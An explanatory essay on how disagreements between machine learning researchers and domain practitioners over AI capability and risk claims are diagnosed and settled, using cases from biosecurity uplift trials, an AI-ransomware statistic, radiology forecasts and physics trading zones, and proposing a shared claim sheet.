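# How disputes between machine learning researchers and domain experts over AI capability claims get settled

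## What is in dispute, and who decides it now

Companies that build AI systems, and researchers who test them, regularly announce that a system can now do skilled work such as finding software flaws, laying out computer chips or troubleshooting virology experiments. People who do that work often draw different conclusions from the same evidence about what the system can do or how much harm it could cause. Companies and governments rely on these judgments when they release a model, restrict it or write rules for it, but no court or standards body is responsible for settling the disagreement.

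One dispute concerns a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Novices with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet (5.2% against 6.6%), although the best models were outscoring experts on written biology tests at the time. Some people took this as confirmation that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot cannot pass on. Others concluded only that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

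People in these disputes often mix up capability claims and risk claims. A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given task, to a stated standard, under stated conditions. A risk claim is a statement that a capability makes some harm more likely or worse. Many people accept a capability claim but reject the risk claim attached to it.

### From a score to a risk

Most of these disputes begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The argument moves from a system's score to the claim that it can do a certain kind of work, then to the claim that people do that work better with it than without it, and finally to the claim that some harm becomes more likely or worse. Each of these three steps needs its own evidence.

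One point in dispute is whether a test score demonstrates a capability. Steph Batalis, a biochemist at a Washington research centre, gives the example that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it out of a list with London, Paris and Rome, and a multiple-choice score measures only the picking. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) points out that a model which spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols has not shown that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Comparisons with experts also need care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions of one virology test, so a model could beat them and still get most of the questions wrong.

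Scores can also understate what a system can do. This happens when elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance, is weak. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the result depends on the prompts, tools and time a model gets, and on the skill of the person using it. A practitioner who tries a model for ten minutes and finds it useless has learned little about the best it can do.

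Unlike capability, uplift is measured in people. It is how much better they do a task with an AI system than with a baseline. The baseline is the comparison researchers choose, such as an unaided person, a person with internet access, or older tools. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline and the task as well as the system. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The 2025 trial, however, found no significant gain when novices had to carry out the laboratory work. A virology test produces a benchmark score when a model takes it alone, but it can also measure uplift when people take it with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used several such tests to measure how much a model helped novices, though only on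 tasks done at a computer.

Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK government's AI institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without stating how much uplift is material.

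Risk then depends on facts that have little to do with the model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model risk using four quantities: how many people would attempt a given attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Capability mostly affects the success rate. It may also draw in more attackers, but no benchmark can measure whether it does.

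An invented example shows how far two people's conclusions can diverge along this chain. An AI system solves 80 of 100 exercises in finding software flaws, and professionals average 50. A machine learning researcher and a hospital's network defender accept those numbers. They also agree that unskilled attackers now make 1,000 break-in attempts a year, that 2% succeed with existing tools, and that each success costs $50,000, for a yearly loss of $1 million.

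| | Researcher | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Capability: share of flaws the system would find in real, unfamiliar software | 60% | 15% |
| Uplift: success rate of unskilled attackers with the system (baseline 2%) | 20% | 3% |
| Attempts per year once the system is public | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $1.5 million |

The defender gives a lower estimate of the capability because the exercises are small and each is known to contain a flaw, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a piece of real software has one. She also gives a lower estimate of the uplift because a novice cannot tell the system's good leads from its bad ones. Suppose a careful test on real software raises her capability estimate to 60%. She could consistently keep her 3% estimate, and the two of them would remain $18.5 million apart. Further argument about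 the benchmark would address only the number they already agree on.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack. He put it at 0.15% without the AI help and 1.0% with it. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These are fairly close to his estimates, but his 90% range for the higher figure ran from 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals his central estimate without the AI help.

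Evidence gets scarcer from benchmarks to uplift studies to real-world harm. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark in a day or so. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to measure uplift, and only nine participants finished the core tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that most such studies will be too small for ordinary statistical significance and will also have to rely on close observation. Murray and colleagues report a shortage of data on harm directly traceable to AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link from test results to real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems. The evidence that is easiest to collect is therefore the least relevant to what policymakers care about, so conclusions about harm rely on judgment.

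### How each side shows that something is true

Machine learning researchers are used to basing their arguments on benchmarks. A team posts a preprint (a paper released before peer review) with a table of scores, and other teams can run the same tests on their own systems within days. This works very well for finding out which of two systems does better on a shared task, and unlike most other methods, it is fast enough to keep up with new models.

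Domain practitioners, the people who do the work a claim is about, look for different evidence. A software maintainer wants a bug report that reproduces and a patch that fixes it. Physicians look for trials with patients in them. A biologist waits for another laboratory to get the same result, and meanwhile asks what the experiment measured. Batalis describes learning to ask this in graduate school, where students critiqued papers every week. If treated cells contain less of a protein, the treatment may have slowed its production or sped up its breakdown, so a paper that claims slower production from the quantity alone has overreached. Someone with that training who reads "the model outperforms experts in virology" wants to know what the experts and the model were doing.

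Practitioners also put weight on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea in the 1950s, and the sociologist Harry Collins showed how much it matters in science. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. In a later case, a Moscow group reported how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating, and Western laboratories failed to repeat the result for about twenty years, until 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) traced the failure partly to missing tacit knowledge.

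Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against AI misuse. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced, and argues that most AI evaluations test textbook knowledge instead. In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist likewise gives more weight to what a person can do at the bench than to any computational benchmark. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) respond in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They argue that only the second skill is much of a barrier, and that the simplest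 routes to harm may not require it.

Machine learning researchers and practitioners do disagree, but knowing someone's profession does not tell you which side they will take. Olvera, who stresses the barrier, writes for an AI institute, while Jia and her colleagues, who play it down, claim about sixty years of laboratory experience between them.

### Who rules on these claims today

Adjudication here means any process that produces a public answer to a disputed claim, whether or not everyone accepts it. It happens in several places at once.

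Developers are usually the first to assess a model's capabilities, and they report their tests in a system card when they release it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights some of OpenAI's recent tests. In one, the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Using unpublished results is sensible because the model cannot have seen the answers in training, but it also means outsiders cannot check the score. Some developers give outside evaluators access to their models. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, access varies by developer, companies often set the scope of the testing, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

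Government evaluators are the closest thing to an official judge of AI capability claims. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes some of its findings, which carry weight because it does not sell the models. In 2025 it reported that models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

Journals hold the most authority with practitioners because editors send each paper to specialists before publishing it, but much of the evidence in these disputes reaches the public by other routes. Hong and colleagues posted their trial as a preprint in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session. Independent analysts can then scrutinize such a study. Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models, in addition to any lack of hands-on skill, had held novices back.

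Expert panels mostly identify where people disagree. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, brought together more than fifty people from AI, biology and government in June 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk and that testing lagged behind the models. They did not agree on how quickly AI would provide uplift in laboratory work, and the report cautions against overconfidence in either direction.

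These disputes are often loudest in the press. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI-run biology project had made its first discovery. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology Review, 950 AI agents had worked for 21 hours and flagged an uncatalogued repeating pattern around a known enzyme. One biologist objected, in a post that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Another, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned of it from his own chats with Claude, which the company denies. The dispute was partly about who found what and when, and partly boundary work, which is arguing over who counts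 as a real expert or what counts as real science in order to gain or keep authority. News stories reported both kinds of disagreement together, and two weeks later Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, still described the dispute as unresolved.

### What counts as settling a dispute well

Disputes can also end because people get tired of them. A dispute is settled well when the sides accept the answer or agree on what still divides them, the answer holds up later, and it arrives in time for the decision that depends on it.

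A settlement can leave some disagreement. If the researcher and the defender in the invented example both wrote down that they differ over the 20% and the 3%, they would have made progress, because someone could then design a study around that gap. Requiring the settlement to hold up later guards against agreement that comes too easily or that one side wins by having more authority.

Good science most often falls short on timing. The sapphire measurements won acceptance only after two decades, which would have been too late for anyone with a decision to make in the meantime. AI leaves even less time. A participant at the 2025 roundtable remarked that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The novice trial was much quicker, but it has still aged. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that tripped up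 its participants. The trial's result can stand as a finding about the models of mid-2025, but an official deciding about this year's model needs a newer result.

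## Finding out why the two sides disagree

A test cannot help settle a dispute about an AI result if the two sides mean different things by "AI-driven", or if they agree on the odds of a mistake but disagree about how bad one would be. Even so, people often want to go straight to a test. Six causes of disagreement are common. Most disputes have more than one, and each cause has its own remedy.

### Words, versions and baselines

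The easiest cause to fix is that the two sides use the same word for different claims. For example, one person says "AI can hack" and means that a model can solve exercises with planted flaws, while another takes it to mean that a model can break into a company that is defending itself. You can recognise this when each side accepts all of the other's evidence but neither changes its mind. To fix it, both sides can stop using the word for a while and write out their claims in full, each with a result that would prove it wrong. Sometimes the written claims are compatible, and there is nothing left to test.

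People also argue about different systems without noticing. A hospital's security lead tried a free chatbot in the spring, a researcher has spent the autumn with a newer model and better tools, and both call what they used "AI". One sign of this is that nobody mentions model names or dates. The two sides can easily check by recording the version, date, settings and tools each person used, then running the security lead's failed task on the newer system. If it fails again, the researcher can no longer reply that the models have improved since.

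A third cause is that the two sides use different baselines. Suppose an AI system finds 30 flaws in a company's software in a month. A researcher compares that with the four a junior tester found, while the company's security lead compares it with the 28 that a free scanner already finds. They agree on the result but disagree about whether it is impressive, which is the usual sign of different baselines. It helps to report the result against both, but whatever the company would use if it did not buy the system should count most.

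### Information or execution

Some disputes are about which step is the bottleneck. For example, someone who thinks attackers mainly lack information will worry much more about a model that answers expert questions than someone who thinks attackers mainly fail at carrying out an attack.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is carrying out the work. Her main evidence is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing. She also argues that people without a background in the field cannot tell when a model's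 advice is wrong.

Her cases are industrial-scale state programmes from long before chatbots, so they are weaker evidence about what a small group could do with a current model. Part of the problem she describes is also a lack of good information, and better models can fix the kind of bad advice that held back novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

A similar disagreement exists in computer security. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), by Sophos, a security company that investigates break-ins, describes an attacker whose AI agents did in days what used to take weeks of manual work. Its analysts nonetheless conclude that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than the fundamentals, because attackers still have to get in, move through the network and take data out by routes that defenders can observe. People who think attackers were mainly short of time would probably find this more alarming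 than people who think they mainly lacked ways in.

Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the person has the right information and carries out the work correctly, and that these chances multiply. If the internet already gives 80% of people the information and 5% can do the work, 4% succeed. A model that supplies perfect information raises this only to 5%. If its advice also doubles the share of people who can do the work, 10% succeed. The two sides may therefore agree that a model can supply a great deal of information and still disagree about how much people could already get from the internet, or about whether advice improves execution.

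You can suspect this cause when one side keeps citing what the model knows and the other keeps citing what people fail to do. The two sides can then list the steps of the task, mark where each expects most attempts to fail, and test the steps they marked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants assessors to ask which stage of a weapons programme a technology speeds up and whether the effect extends beyond that stage. She also wants them to watch what scientists can do with AI tools.

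### Standards of proof

Two people can agree on how likely a claim is to be true and still disagree about whether to act on it. Let p be that probability, F the loss from acting on the claim if it is false, and M the loss from ignoring it if it is true. Acting makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so p has to exceed F / (F + M).

Suppose both people put the probability of danger at 20%. One thinks a false alarm and a missed danger would be equally bad, so her threshold for acting is 50% and she waits. The other thinks a missed danger would be nine times worse, so his threshold is 10% and he acts. Another benchmark might change their 20% estimate, but it wouldn't help them agree on a threshold.

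The two sides may disagree because they require different amounts of evidence before acting. This is the case when one side says "there is no evidence" while the other says "we can't rule it out". The remedy is to ask each person how probable they think the claim is and, separately, at what probability they would act. Practitioners don't always require more evidence than researchers. A physician might refuse to use an AI diagnosis without a clinical trial, yet want a hospital to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on much weaker evidence. Her positions would be consistent because the consequences of error differ.

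### Interest and status

The last cause is that people have something to gain or lose. They may want funding, sales, jobs or recognition as the expert. Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gave sociologists the term "boundary work" for one way people pursue these interests. He studied how scientists publicly drew the line between science and everything else, and what they gained by drawing it in a particular place, rather than looking for the feature that separates the two, as philosophers had long done.

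One of his cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures in Victorian London. Tyndall was competing with the clergy for authority and with engineers for credit and money. He described science as practical and based on observation when he was setting it apart from religion, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he was setting it apart from engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose between them according to which rival he was facing.

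Gieryn also wrote about phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists and philosophers kept phrenologists out of the institutions of science, and George Combe, one of them, failed to win the university's chair of logic. Combe insisted that he was the one following the evidence. Gieryn's third case is from 1982, when American officials wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by separating basic research from technology and attributing most of the risk to technology, which protected scientists' freedom to publish.

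The rivalries in these cases were over authority, jobs and autonomy, which are also at stake in AI disputes. Security practitioners dismiss a machine learning team as "not real security people". Machine learning researchers say that the practitioners "do not understand scaling", meaning the tendency of models to improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. The sign of boundary work is an objection to the speaker that would apply equally to anything else they said.

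Insults in these disputes often contain a claim that can be checked, and asking the speaker for specifics can bring it out. A security practitioner can say what a real security person would have noticed, for example that an exercise leaves out the alarms a company would have running. A researcher can say what scaling predicts, for which task and by what date. If the speaker can't give specifics like these, the remark was only about status.

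Naming a motive does not refute a claim, because people with something to gain are sometimes right, but a motive does affect how much weight their word deserves. If a company would announce a new threat whether or not the threat was real, its announcement is not evidence that the threat is real or that it is imaginary. A motive matters even less when the company publishes its data and method, because other people can check those without trusting the company. Both sides usually have a motive. A vendor gains from a frightening forecast, and an expert gains when people believe that only experts can do the work.

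### The 80% ransomware figure

Several of these causes contributed to a dispute over ransomware, which criminals use to lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) reported that "threat actors utilizing AI" were behind 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan business school, and two worked at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

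They got the percentage by labelling eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counting every attack by those groups, 2,272 out of 2,811, without checking each attack for AI. A gang that used a chatbot once to polish a ransom note could therefore have all of its attacks counted. The evidence for the labels was also thin. They credited one gang, Akira, with 314 attacks in 2024, but the web article they cited for it had a title warning that Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

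Another problem with the total of 2,811 is that it appears to cover only ten gangs, not all recorded ransomware. Later in the paper, Siegel and colleagues give yearly counts for ten gangs they call AI-associated, and the 2024 counts add up to exactly 2,811. The eight AI-enabled gangs account for 2,272 of these, and the other two, Play and Medusa, for 539. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' total.

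The wording also grew stronger as people repeated it, and a claim about who carried out an attack became one about how they did it. The paper's summary states that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks, and its subtitle includes "AI-Driven". MIT CAMS's *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*, from the same research group, records a speaker giving the 80% figure as fact. By September 2025 Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, was telling readers of a security news site that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals were running whole campaigns with autonomous AI systems.

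TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense". He said the paper listed nearly every major ransomware group without evidence that it used AI, and that he knew the claim was untrue because he monitored many of the groups. He added that the paper included Emotet, malware that had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he had laughed at the title and then harder at the method.

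MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying that the authors were updating it in response to reviews. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that people should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. These claims are much weaker than the one in the subtitle. If the paper had made only these claims in April, practitioners would probably not have disputed them.

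Commercial interest also played a part. Beaumont said the paper resembled marketing, and a security company does benefit when executives fear AI-driven attacks. But the paper failed because it did not show that the gangs used AI, and it would have failed even if no company had been involved. Beaumont's appeal to his own monitoring was partly a claim to status, but it was also evidence, because others who track the same gangs could check it.

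The objections settled whether the paper had proved its number, but not how much ransomware involves AI, which may have changed since. In October 2026 a similar number appeared in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Its first sentence says that criminals used AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims, but the headline gives the figure as a share of attacks.

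The survey covered 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (2026). About 69% of the organisations had suffered several within a year. A company attacked four times could count towards the 84% even if only one of those attacks involved AI. The figure also depends on what staff reported about their attackers' methods, which victims cannot always see. It is better evidence than the 2025 paper offered that AI is now common in ransomware, but it does not correct the 80.83%, because the two figures measure different things.

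### Radiologists and the reading of scans

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, over 50% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Deena Mousa wrote in Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places that year, more than 1,200.

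The claim about reading images has held up much better than the advice about training. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and a single radiologist read most of them. Results from 2025 showed that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The usual check on whether screening has missed dangerous tumours is the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, and results from 2026 showed that this rate was no higher in the AI group.

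The 44% saving comes largely from replacing a second reader, but American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. An American radiologist and a Swedish one could reasonably expect different savings from the same trial because their baselines differ.

In his 2016 remark, Hinton moved from a claim about a task to a claim about a job. A forecast that software will read images better than people is a capability claim. Whether hospitals will need fewer radiologists also depends on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors order. A time study in Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent a little over a third of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures.

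Suppose AI halves the time a radiologist spends on images, from 36% of the working day to 18%. The same staff can then do the same work in 82% of the hours. If the total amount of work grows by 5% a year, the hours return to their original level in about four years. Hospitals could therefore keep hiring radiologists even as AI became very good at reading scans, so hiring alone is poor evidence of what the software can do. A radiologist who cites the Mayo Clinic's staff numbers to show that AI cannot read scans shares Hinton's mistaken assumption that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if it could.

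The two possible mistakes would also have had different consequences. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, and he had been wrong, they would have been short of radiologists for years, since training one takes most of a decade. If they had kept training them and he had been right, some young doctors would have had to change specialty. A hospital director could therefore have thought Hinton was probably right and still have kept the training places open.

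### Whether the disagreement is about values

These remedies would achieve little if disputes over AI were really clashes of moral values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and since revised, is the most systematic attempt to check. It used several language models to extract guests' arguments about the risks and effects of AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. This produced 1,943 conclusions, along with the premises behind each one.

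The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Then the researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, including arguments by people who had never met, and had the models find pairs of premises that could not both be true. They kept track of the "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers resolved the others. People on a technology podcast talk about facts a great deal, so the researchers also needed a baseline. If facts make up 39% of the premises in two arguments, about 39% of the disagreements should be about facts by chance.

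| Type of root disagreement | Human extinction: found | Human extinction: expected | Jobs: found | Jobs: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In both debates, the speakers disagreed mostly about causes and about what will happen, and they disagreed about values less often than chance would predict. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate over extinction risk from AI, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

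The debate over AI companions is a partial exception. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion app, claims that chatbots can reduce measured loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not deny this, but he questions whether a relationship with a machine counts as the good that she is measuring. Values and definitions came up more often than expected, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the difference was not statistically significant.

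Koçak and colleagues match remedies to types of disagreement, much like the diagnosis above. Accumulating evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, critical tests can narrow causal disagreements, and differences over definitions or values need translation or negotiation. They note that an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a study designed jointly by people who disagree, also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts.

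The researchers did not judge whether any argument was sound. About three-quarters of the conclusions had at least one unstated premise, which the models had to fill in, and unstated premises were most common where values were involved. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was mostly accurate, but the reasons guests give on a podcast may not be why they hold a view.

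The podcast guests were also arguing about the future of society, and very few were disputing a particular test result, so their arguments probably make current facts look less important than they are in disputes over capability claims. For example, Beaumont and the MIT Sloan authors disagreed about whether particular gangs were using AI in 2024, a factual question the authors could have looked into before they published.

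## Stating the claim so that both sides mean the same thing

Much of the argument over the paper's 80% ransomware figure was about what "AI-driven" meant. The researchers and their critics could have agreed on a definition before anyone counted attacks, even if they disagreed about AI in general. Physicists have done something harder, agreeing on what a measurement would show while disagreeing about the nature of what they were measuring.

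### How physicists cooperated without agreeing

In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of physics Peter Galison asks how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders manage to work together. They have separate journals and conferences, and they often disagree about which particles exist and what would demonstrate it. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of scientific revolutions, had argued that scientists with rival theories use even basic words like "mass" in ways that do not translate. If so, the three kinds of physicist should hardly be able to collaborate.

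Galison took his answer from anthropologists who study trade. In one Colombian valley, landowners see money as neutral and able to grow into capital. Some of the peasants who shop with them believe that if a godparent hides a peso note during a baptism, the note can receive the blessing, and will then return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The two groups can still trade money for eggs. A trading zone is a place where people agree on the rules of an exchange without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean.

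The mass of the electron is his example from physics. In the early 1900s Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Albert Einstein started from clocks and rulers and had no such theory of matter. They meant different things by "mass", but each theory predicted how heavy a very fast electron should seem when electric and magnetic fields push it sideways, and Walter Kaufmann measured that. When his results contradicted Lorentz's prediction, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he accepted that it was the right kind of test and worked out predictions for it. Later measurements supported Einstein's and Lorentz's predictions.

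Groups that work together for longer develop a common language. Linguists call a simplified trade language a pidgin, or a creole once it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Galison sees a pidgin forming at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, where physicists and electrical engineers sat at neighbouring desks and built radar during the Second World War. The engineers' usual circuit calculations failed because microwaves leak out of ordinary components. The physicists could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations, but solving them from scratch for every piece of hardware was impractical.

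Julian Schwinger's theory group found a way between the two by working out, for each awkward component, an imaginary circuit of ordinary parts that would give the same output for the same input. Engineers could then use familiar circuit algebra without learning field theory. After the war, the pidgin became a creole because students could train in microwave electronics as its own subject.

Galison, in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, tells a similar story about bomb design at Los Alamos. Physicists there needed to know how neutrons spread through the core of a nuclear weapon, but they could not measure this closely enough or solve the equations. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others instead had a computer follow a sample of neutrons, using random numbers to decide what happened to each one, and called the method Monte Carlo. In the same way, you can estimate your chance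 of winning at solitaire by playing a few hundred games and counting the wins. People who worked on number theory, weather prediction and hydrogen bombs could all use the method, even though they had no theory in common.

A trading zone can also consist of a single number that both sides can calculate. Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* describes a clash around 1990 between mathematicians and physicists working on string theory, a proposed theory of the basic constituents of matter. The mathematicians had spent decades counting the curves of certain kinds that fit on a particular surface. The physicists said they could do the same counts in hours, using a method the mathematicians found incomprehensible. For one kind of curve, the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Both sides could see that at least one answer was wrong without accepting the other's method.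 The mathematicians then found a mistake in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

### The claim sheet

Disputes over AI rarely have a number like that, because the two sides have not agreed on a question narrow enough to produce one. A written form can help them agree on such a question. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how a form served a similar purpose at Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, but he depended on amateur collectors who cared about preserving California's wildlife and on hired hands who wanted to be paid.

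Grinnell gave all his collectors a form with exact instructions on what to record, so that a stranger's specimen came with the same information as his own. Star and Griesemer call such forms boundary objects, along with maps and museum collections. A boundary object has to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and still be recognisably the same to everyone who uses it. They conclude that people can cooperate without consensus.

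A simple form can also help an outsider join in. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes a political scientist, Shannon Conley, who joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver with no background in genetics. She learned to copy a DNA sequence with help from a colleague and a one-page sheet listing the quantities to track for each sample. Her colleague photographed one of her results as an example for others.

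Benchmarks are also boundary objects, which is part of the trouble with them. In the invented example, the researcher and the hospital's defender accepted the same score but drew different conclusions from it. A form for a disputed claim therefore has to specify both the result and how each side will interpret it, which can fit on one page.

| Line | What the two sides write |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, with its date, settings and tools |
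| Task | One activity, and the material the system gets to work on |
| User | Who operates the system, and how skilled they are |
| Baseline | The person, tool or older model they will compare it with |
| Budget | Money, computing and time, for the system and for the baseline |
| Success threshold | The result that would count as success, and who checks it |
| Conclusions | What each side would conclude from each possible result |

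Drafting works best if each side fills in the sheet alone before they compare, because people who draft together tend to settle on wording vague enough for both to accept. Any differences between the drafts give the two sides something narrower to argue about than the original dispute. If the task line contains the word "and", they probably need a separate sheet for each task.

The last line takes the most work. Each side goes through the possible results and writes down what it would believe after each one. If someone writes the same conclusion for every result, the test is not a crux for them, because no result would change their mind. Learning this before running the test takes much less work than learning it afterward.

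### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the announcement, models had become strikingly good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in a program) and developing exploits (working methods of taking advantage of those flaws), and Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills".

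Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, while its previous best model had managed two. Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie replied in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, and called the company's published examples a "highlight reel". Contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings on 198 flaws, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures.

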